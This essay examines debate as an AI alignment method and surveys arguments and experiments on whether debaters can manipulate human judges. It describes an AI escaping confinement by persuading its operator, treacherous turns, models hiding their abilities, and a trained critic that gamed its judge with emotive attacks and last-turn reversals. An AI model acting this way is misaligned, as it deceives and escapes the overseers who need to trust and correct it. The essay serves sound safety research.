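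The idea comes from an older argument about confining dangerous AI. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a sufficiently intelligent system could talk its way out of confinement, even if its only connection to the outside were a text link to a human operator who meant to refuse to release it. Irving and colleagues cited him when they wrote that a strong misaligned AI, one with goals its developers didn't intend, might persuade a person to do dangerous things through text alone. Debate training needs such a text link and rewards the system for influencing the person who reads its text.

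A manipulative debater that only wants to win has to get the judge to pick the wrong winner. One that wants to escape could use the debate to ask her for something other than a verdict. The rewards in debate can discourage the first kind of attack but not necessarily the second, because a debater trying to escape might not care about losing.

### The defences in the 2018 paper

Irving and colleagues thought a single short sentence was unlikely to be enough for a mind hack. If debaters can make only short statements, Alice needs many of them. Bob can speak in between, and he can win by pointing out what Alice is trying to do.

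They also thought people might be able to detect the first successful hacks safely. For example, a debater that was learning to hack judges might start to win every time it spoke first. In self-play both debaters would know the trick, so whoever used it first would win. But they conceded that this sign would not help against a treacherous turn, Nick Bostrom's term for a system that behaves well until it is strong enough to stop doing so, because the first successful hack might free the system from human control.

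The researchers were uneasy about relying both on debaters staying honest throughout training and on Bob being able to correct a sudden attack. Each makes debate safer, but if Alice never attacks, Bob may never learn how to respond, and training could fail the first time a debater does attack.

They saw the same difficulty with the software that runs the debate. Alice might exploit a bug that makes both debaters win forever. Bob could win by reporting her attempt, but he has little reason to once the bug makes him win too.

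### Wei Dai's objections

In the May 2018 discussion of the paper, Wei Dai pointed out that Bob has to detect the same weakness in the judge, recognise that Alice is exploiting it, and find a way to convince the judge before the manipulation takes effect. Wei Dai asked how anyone could know that people have only the kinds of weakness for which Bob can do all this.

Suppose Bob succeeds at each of these tasks 95% of the time. He then stops 86% of attacks, and the other 14% succeed. If Alice would otherwise win half her debates, attacking is a bad strategy and training should discourage it. If she is defending a weak answer and would otherwise win only 10% of the time, attacking is her best option. An imperfect opponent can therefore remove most of the incentive to attack, though not for debaters who are already losing. Reducing the incentive helps little if a single successful attack lets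 the system escape.

Wei Dai also doubted the warning sign, because a debater might be able to win when speaking second too, or might win only on questions where it could disguise the hack as a legitimate argument. For example, if a judge is vulnerable to conspiracy theories, a debater might be able to exploit this only when the question is about history or current events.

A hack that works on few questions would be hard to spot in the overall results. If the first speaker wins every debate on 3% of the questions and half the debates on the rest, its overall win rate is 51.5%. Researchers would need more than 4,000 debates to distinguish this reliably from an even contest. If they suspected the right topic, ten debates on it might be enough, since the first speaker would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning all ten by luck.

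Christiano, one of the paper's three authors, replied that he was "not sold on debate as a defense against this kind of attack". Wei Dai asked whether the paper was more optimistic than Christiano was, and Christiano called its wording a compromise not far from his own view. He agreed that one short sentence probably wouldn't be enough to manipulate a judge and that early hacks might be detectable. He thought short statements would help but wouldn't fix the problem.

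Keeping statements short also protects the judge less in long debates. Two hundred statements of 20 words give Alice 4,000 words. Bob can answer each one, but this protects the judge only if Bob notices what the statements are building up to.

### Searching harder than human judgement can withstand

In a long comment under Ngo's post of January 2021, Yudkowsky explained why he expected such weaknesses. He imagined a system that produces sentences and a human operator who rates each one from 1 to 100. He set aside the possibility that the system would plan to seize the rating button, and asked what would go wrong if it optimized only for a high rating on its next sentence.

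His answer was that people can reliably recognise good arguments only if the search for persuasive ones stays below a certain intensity. Human brains evolved among human persuaders, so their defences are probably roughly a match for them. A system that produces sentences people rate more highly than any a person could write must be searching harder than a person does, and if it searches hard enough, he expected it to "break the brain behind it".

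He supported this with a simple statistical model. Let V be an argument's real quality, U the rating it receives, and D the amount by which the rating overstates the quality, so that U = V + D. If V and D are independent and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, an argument rated 3 has an expected quality of 1.5. If the variance of D is instead 10, an argument rated 11 has an expected quality of 1. Choosing the highest-rated argument still gives a better one than average, but much of its rating is error.

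The outlook is worse if ratings are much less reliable for some unusual arguments. Suppose 999 arguments in 1,000 follow the first pattern, but D has a standard deviation of 10 for the remaining one. The unusual kind then makes up only about 0.5% of arguments rated above 2 (about the best one in 13), but 96% of those rated above 6 (about the best one in 3,500). A modest search would therefore seem safe, while a harder search against the same judge would find mostly arguments that fool her.

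Yudkowsky's own example was the early search engine AltaVista. Pages that mentioned omelets often contained omelet recipes, until spammers had a reason to fill their sales pages with the word. He also compared persuasion to attacks on computers, some of which exploit physical effects that the defenders don't know about. Someone who read the code for such an attack would not see why it would work. If attacks on people were like this, Bob might read Alice's statement and notice nothing wrong with it.

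But the operator in Yudkowsky's example hears from only one system. In a debate, D is the error that remains after Bob has replied. The argument applies to debate only if some statements still mislead the judge after the best available reply, and the statistics can't show whether such statements exist.

Ngo replied that he thought he agreed with all of this, and that he valued debate partly for this reason, since it might help people reliably judge more complex arguments. He expected debate to fail eventually but hoped it would first help researchers find a better way to align AI. He said he had no strong intuition about whether that hope was justified.

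Another commenter suggested having people judge single steps of an argument without seeing the earlier ones, as they could with a mathematical proof. A debater would then have very little text with which to manipulate any one judge. The commenter didn't know whether people could split arguments on ordinary questions this way.

A third commenter considered avoiding the problem by using many copies of a system only about as capable as a person. The commenter warned that this might be harder than it sounds, because training a system to perform at a human level and remain aligned may be a much narrower target than training it to get the highest rating by manipulating the operator.

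### Changing what the judge values

Later in 2018, Wei Dai argued in "Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety" that AI systems could unintentionally damage people's judgement. Machine-learning systems often fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to cause errors, and in situations unlike those they were trained on. Wei Dai saw no reason to think human values were any different. Even well-meaning systems might give humans so much power so quickly, or put them in such unfamiliar situations, that people's moral development couldn't keep up.

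The second neglected problem was that someone might deliberately corrupt people's values. A commenter saw this as one case of a more general problem, in which AI systems that each serve their own users well do harm by competing. The commenter also thought people might need to be more cautious for longer, and humbler about their knowledge and moral views.

If a debate changed the judge's values, the opposing debater might have no lie to expose. The judge might also approve of the change afterwards, so asking her would not settle whether someone had manipulated her.

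Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) is more tentative. She was moderately confident that thinking about powerful persuasion helps people understand existential risk from AI, but wasn't sure it was a separate threat. It might be one example of the difficulty of alignment, or just one factor in how the world changes over the next decade or two. She also thought she had focused too much on whether dangerous persuasion would arrive before misaligned systems that plan strategically. The bigger risk might be that people solve alignment in a narrow sense but aren't philosophically competent enough to handle persuasive AI. This concern is about society in general, not about who would win a debate.

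### What would have to be true

The warning about debate holds only if people have weaknesses that text can exploit, training finds those weaknesses, and the opponent's reply comes too late.

Researchers could look for weaknesses in judges by choosing questions that judges almost always answer correctly, including some about well-established history, and asking the strongest available debater to defend the wrong answers with no opponent. Good arguments for these answers shouldn't exist, so if many judges changed their minds, something other than good arguments must have swayed them. If none of 300 judges did, the true rate of changed minds would probably be below 1% for that debater and similar judges and questions. People could still have a weakness however many attempts failed, but one clear success would be enough to show that it exists.

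Training could find a weakness in the judge that a random search would probably miss. If one statement in a billion works, a system that tries a million at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding one. In training, statements that partly work earn some reward and lead to better ones, and a system that can reason about people might work out an attack before trying it. Yudkowsky made the same point about computer attacks, which an intelligent attacker can design even if they might never happen by accident.

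A later forum commenter argued that debaters that plan how to win would very likely think of hacking the judge, while debaters that don't plan would be too weak to do anything important. The commenter afterwards called this a false dichotomy. Researchers could test the premise by saving copies of a debater throughout training and trying each copy on the well-established questions with new judges. A steady rise in wrong verdicts would support the premise. When Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters on verdicts, the judge became more accurate, but it was a language model and may not share people's weaknesses.

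The timing of the reply is the easiest part to study, because researchers can use any text that has already misled judges. One group of judges would read the text alone, a second would read it followed by an opponent's reply, and a third would read the opponent's warning first. If the reply restored judges' accuracy, then an opponent can correct them after they have read the text. If only the advance warning worked, speaking order would matter a great deal. For ordinary persuasion, the evidence suggests that having an opponent helps, since judges in the COVID-19 experiment abandoned correct answers less often in debates than after talking to a single adviser.

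### How persuasive current systems are

Current AI systems can be more persuasive than experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with skilled people in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages with a person or an AI, without being told which, typically for 14 minutes, and rated the position again. The researchers measured each group's effect against a control conversation about a neutral topic.

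The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, each of whom had reached at least the semifinals of a leading international contest. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Their effect on agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
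| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. The debaters did not improve significantly, and the AI still led by 4.1 points. Of the 275 people tested as persuaders in the first two experiments, none had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

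The AI lost its lead only when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters. With its average reply cut from 294 words to 55 and a delay of about 92 seconds, the difference between the AI and the coached debaters fell to zero, give or take about 1.7 points. This somewhat supports the 2018 proposal to keep statements short. But the researchers changed length and speed together, so the result doesn't show which mattered, and the restricted AI was still as persuasive as the best-prepared people in the study.

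Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied. So false claims can be persuasive without exploiting any unusual weakness. In a debate, an opponent could challenge them.

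In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

These effects are much weaker than a mind hack, which would have to work on almost anyone within a few sentences and make people act against their own judgement when much more than a pound was at stake. Among people who at first opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

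The conversations were about policies on which reasonable people disagree, and some participants may have changed their minds for good reasons. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on AI persuasion, suggests there may often be no clear line between rational and manipulative persuasion, for example when someone selects facts to support a case. The experiments therefore show that AI can be more persuasive than skilled people, but not that it can override participants' reasoning. They also don't show what a system trained over millions of debates to win verdicts could do, because the researchers only instructed existing models to persuade.

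### Wording that no result could refute

The claim that a sufficiently capable debater can override any judge's reasoning is hard to refute by experiment. If an experiment finds no manipulation, a critic can say the debaters were too weak. If those debaters easily beat the best human debaters, the critic can still say they are hiding their abilities.

Either answer might be correct, since a weak system's failure is poor evidence about a much stronger one, and a system planning a treacherous turn would hide its abilities. But a critic who always allows both answers makes the claim unfalsifiable, because safe results can never count against it. Yudkowsky's comment has part of this problem, since he didn't say how hard a search must be to count as "hard enough".

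His reasoning suggests that judges should do well against moderately strong debaters and then get worse as the search becomes more intense. A critic could make this testable by predicting where the decline will begin. One such prediction is that by the time debaters trained by self-play win 90% of their debates against the best human debaters, at least 5% of judges will give wrong verdicts on questions they can answer correctly unaided. Nobody could have tested this in 2018, but a lower rate of wrong verdicts with debaters of that strength would refute it. Ngo's hope that debate will fail only after it has done enough good needs a similar threshold.

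Researchers can also partly test the claim that systems are hiding their abilities. One team could train several models to be unusually persuasive and hide it, mix them with ordinary models, and ask a second team to find them. If the second team found nearly all of them, critics would have less reason to attribute other safe results to hiding. If it missed most, safe results from debate training would be much weaker evidence than they seem.

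## Questions whose answers nobody can check

A debater can look safer in tests than it is in use, even if it isn't hiding anything. Suppose it has learned to say whatever the judge will find most convincing. When it is tested on subjects people know well, the truth is usually the most convincing answer, so it tells the truth and passes. But a false answer may be more convincing on subjects people know little about, and the debater would then give false answers because it is still doing what it learned to do.

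In 2020, a commenter on Barnes and colleagues' report on the physics debates asked whether anyone had made progress on the risk that debate trains systems to convince people, whether or not what they say is true. The commenter argued that such a system would seem honest on training questions whose answers people can establish without the debate, but that on other questions the effect would be much like a treacherous turn, even if the system had never planned one.

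Another reader was also quite worried, but thought this was an empirical question about human psychology and training. The reader thought a small group of people who judge well would be enough to make debate usable, and that it would help to know which mental tools they need. The reader saw no way to find out without running many debates with human judges.

The reply is right that researchers can measure things such as who judges well on questions with known answers. But it doesn't explain how they would notice a failure on questions without known answers. Barnes and colleagues similarly doubted whether good results would hold for superhuman debaters. The two problems are likely to arise together, because people will most want superhuman help with questions whose answers they can't check.

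Supporters of debate hope that hard questions can always be reduced to easy ones. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on debate research, the speaker hoped that people could trace any answer they rely on back to something a person fully understood. If so, a judge could at least partly check the answer to any question.

Irving and colleagues gave some reasons to doubt this, even for unbiased judges. Letting an opponent challenge any part of a debater's summary works if the pieces of evidence can simply be added together, but they weren't sure it works otherwise. An argument may also depend on a method of reasoning that the judge has never encountered, as an argument about a drug trial depends on statistics. The debater must first persuade the judge that the method is sound, and Irving and colleagues thought this might be impossible.

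### What researchers can't see without the answer

Suppose one debater answers 1,000 questions honestly. Another is honest on the 900 that people can check, but on the other 100 it gives whichever answer the judge is most likely to accept. Researchers can't distinguish the two by testing them on the 900 questions. On the other 100, they can record the judge's verdicts but can't check whether any of them are right. The dishonest debater will win at least as often as the honest one, so training on verdicts doesn't reward it for becoming honest.

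*Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* describes an experiment on competition mathematics that illustrates how much depends on having the answers. The researchers trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters both as a proposer, which offered a solution to a problem, and as a critic, which attacked that solution. A smaller Llama model then judged whether the solution was valid. The proposer chose its own answer, as in the 2018 proposal, and the rewards depended only on the judge's verdict.

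The proposer's solutions became more accurate over training, and improved more than when it trained against the same judge without a critic. But in a longer version of the debate, in which the proposer could reply and the critic had the last word, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, as it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. It agreed in its first turn that the solution appeared correct, then declared it wrong in its last turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. The same thing happened with a stronger judge, but more gradually and less severely.

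The critic was manipulating the judge, since it used the same attack on right and wrong solutions. The solutions kept improving anyway, apparently because the proposer still did best by offering its best solution, even when it was likely to lose. So manipulated verdicts don't always produce worse answers. The evidence is preliminary, because the published comparison used a single random seed and the researchers had put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for the version without a critic.

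The researchers could detect the judge's decline only because every problem had a known answer. If the system had been proposing research plans, they would have seen the judge reject more plans, but couldn't have told whether the judge was getting worse or the critic was getting better at finding real flaws. They would have preferred to measure truthfulness or honesty instead of accuracy, but left that for later because both are harder to define.

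### Predictions and hidden facts

In most debate experiments, somebody knows the answer and withholds it from the judge. Other questions have no answer yet but will get one, such as whether a drug will pass its next trial. Researchers can save the judge's verdict and score it when the result arrives. This is slow, but the result doesn't depend on anything the debaters said.

Many practical questions can never be checked against a result, because they concern what would happen under each of several choices, and people make only one. If a city closes its centre to cars, nobody will find out what would have happened if the centre had stayed open.

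Irving and colleagues found that debates about uncertain futures also favour a particular kind of lie. One debater, Alice, can describe a sequence of events in which each step is plausible but the whole is extremely unlikely. If each of ten steps has a one-in-three chance of following from the one before, the chance of all ten happening is about one in 59,000. Her opponent, Bob, can answer with an equally plausible story that ends differently, which suggests that stories can't settle the question. But he can use the same reply against an honest forecast. The researchers left open how to design a natural debate for such questions.

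A question can also have a definite answer that nobody can ever check. Irving and colleagues gave the example of a coin toss whose result stays hidden. Two debaters can argue for heads and tails as long as they like, but the judge learns nothing about how the coin landed.

### Moral disagreement

Irving and colleagues accepted that someone could believe debate works for pictures of cats and dogs but doubt that it works for complex moral questions. In particular, they asked whether arguments could move people away from mistaken moral sentiments.

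Moral beliefs are harder to check than a myth about goldfish, which a person can test, at least in principle, by observing goldfish. Suppose a judge thinks it doesn't matter how people treat fish, and after a debate she thinks it matters a great deal. The debater may have corrected a mistake or talked her into one. Her confidence doesn't show which, since she would probably feel just as confident either way.

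Moral questions that people once got wrong, such as whether slavery is acceptable, would be hard to use as tests of debate. Nearly everyone now agrees on the answer, so researchers would struggle to find judges who still need convincing. That agreement is also weaker evidence than a measurement would be, because persuasion helped produce it.

Some questions may have no right answer because their terms are vague. A commenter on the 2020 report gave the example "Are viruses alive?" People made progress on it by learning how viruses work and no longer insisting on a yes or no. Debate rules could allow for such questions by letting the judge declare a tie. But the commenter noted that a tie wouldn't always help with questions of value. If someone has to choose between two actions, a tie over which is right doesn't help them decide.

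### Debates that never settle

The two sides in a dispute about a mathematical proof can usually agree on what would count as a mistake. In philosophy, they may not agree even on that. If one side appeals to an intuition and the other denies that intuitions are evidence, they begin arguing about what counts as evidence, and there is no rule for deciding when that argument is finished.

Metaphilosophy is the study of how philosophy works and what makes philosophical reasoning good or bad. In February 2019 Wei Dai linked to the debate proposal by Irving and colleagues in a post called "Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy". A later interview with Wei Dai, Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, discusses whether people need to solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AI systems on crucial questions about the long-run future. Philosophy may have a correct method that nobody has identified,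 in which case debate judges may reward arguments that only appear to follow it. If it has no correct method, people would have to decide which ways of reasoning they accept before leaving these questions to AI.

The 2018 proposal partly answered this problem by rewarding a debater for showing that a question can't be settled. In the vacation debate, Alice could say that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. To rebut her, Bob would have to find an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets, including those the judge finds hard to compare with it. Irving and colleagues also described a debate about who would win a long game, in which Alice says the game will take more than 100 moves to resolve. The two then play, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to hold out, and Alice is right if Bob hasn't won after 100 moves.

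Unlike a board game, a moral argument has no legal moves or final position, so it is harder to tell whether a debater really had a chance to win. Barnes and colleagues listed delay and confusion among the tactics a dishonest debater might use to force a draw. When a moral debate ends without a resolution, the judge may not know whether the question is really unsettled or one debater kept it from being resolved.

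### Withholding the answer from the judge

Experiments in which only the judge doesn't know the answer can test part of the generalisation argument. Irving and colleagues described this as replacing a debater who "thinks better" with one who "knows more". They were optimistic about learning from human debates in which the debaters have more time, information or expertise than the judge.

Most of these experiments compare how well judges do with and without debate. To test the 2020 comment, researchers would train debaters only on questions that the judges can check, then test them on questions that only experts can answer. For example, they could train on school physics and test on graduate physics, with the same judges. Judges being right after 85% of the school debates and 84% of the graduate ones would count against the warning for this kind of question, while a fall to 55% would fit the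 warning.

But experts have already answered every question in such a test using methods that people understand. Those methods may not work on the questions nobody can answer. A good result would make debate more credible for questions slightly beyond what the judges know, and extending that credibility to harder questions would each time require experts who know more.

### Watching whether the judge settles

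A second test works even when researchers don't know the correct answers. They can ask for the judge's opinion during the debate, as Irving and colleagues suggested, and check whether it is still changing at the end. If it is, the verdict depends on when the debate stopped.

Researchers might well have caught the critic in the mathematics experiment with this check. If a judge accepted a solution until the final turn and then rejected it, they could notice that large, late change without knowing the solution to the problem.

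A settled opinion is less informative than one that keeps swinging. The judge in the three-switch example stays at even odds throughout the debate, although the light is on. Another judge may settle on a falsehood because both debaters have used up their best arguments, or because she is tired. On a moral question, repeated swings are a good reason not to act on the verdict, but a stable opinion doesn't show that the verdict is right.

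### Swapping sides and speaking order

Kovařík and Carey's test of reversing the speaking order can also give a minimum error rate for the judge. If one of two opposing answers is correct and the verdict changes when the order is reversed, the judge must have been wrong once, even if nobody knows which time.

Suppose researchers hold debates in both orders on 100 questions, and the winning answer changes on 30 of them.

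| Result of swapping the order | Questions | Verdicts | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning answer changes | 30 | 60 | exactly 30 |
| Winning answer stays the same | 70 | 140 | between 0 and 140 |
| Total | 100 | 200 | between 30 and 170 |

The judge was therefore wrong between 15% and 85% of the time. If no verdict had changed, her error rate could have been anywhere from 0% to 100%.

Swapping which debater defends which answer works in the same way. If the same debater wins both times, the verdict depends on that debater's skill or style. The swap is most useful when the debaters are people or two different models, because copies of one model are about equally good at debating.

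Neither swap reveals whether an answer has an advantage of its own, such as a judge who already believes it or a more moving story to support it.

To remove any advantage from speaking order, Irving and colleagues suggested having debaters speak simultaneously, asking the judge to compare two debates with the order reversed, or giving one side extra points, as Go players do. The researchers in the mathematics experiment also suggested simultaneous final statements, along with a large penalty for critics whose objections are spurious. They didn't know whether such repairs would make the method robust or whether subtler failures would keep appearing. Equalising the two sides also hides a warning sign, because the judge may still be voting for reasons unrelated to the truth even if extra points make the first and second speakers win equally often.

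### The 2025 safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving set out what a developer would have to show before relying on a system trained by debate. Their example is an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by producing false results.

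The developer has to defend four claims: the system has become good at debate, being good at debate makes it mostly honest, it will not become much less honest once in use, and it does work where some errors are tolerable.

The second claim depends on what people reward. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists "good human input" as an assumption: human judgements, or a model's imitation of them, must reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that people judge. People don't need to be able to answer the original research question, because they see only the small claims on which debates end. But someone still has to show that people judge those small claims well, and for claims about which research direction is more promising, there may be no answers to compare their judgements with.

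The third claim addresses the worry that the system will face questions unlike those it was trained on. Debate training would continue while the system is in use, so the training would also cover new kinds of question. This helps if judges can tell who is right about the new questions, but otherwise the extra training rewards the system for whatever persuades them.

The fourth claim is that occasional wrong answers do limited damage. After a critic questioned it, one of the researchers agreed that it was the weakest part of the sketch. They had spent less time on it because they eventually hoped to cover high-stakes uses, which would need a different argument. The researcher also said they had paid too little attention to the chance that people would not follow the planned safeguards, perhaps because the system persuaded them not to. Still, the researcher was more optimistic than the critic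 that debate, combined with controls on what the system can do, could handle these problems well enough for a useful period.
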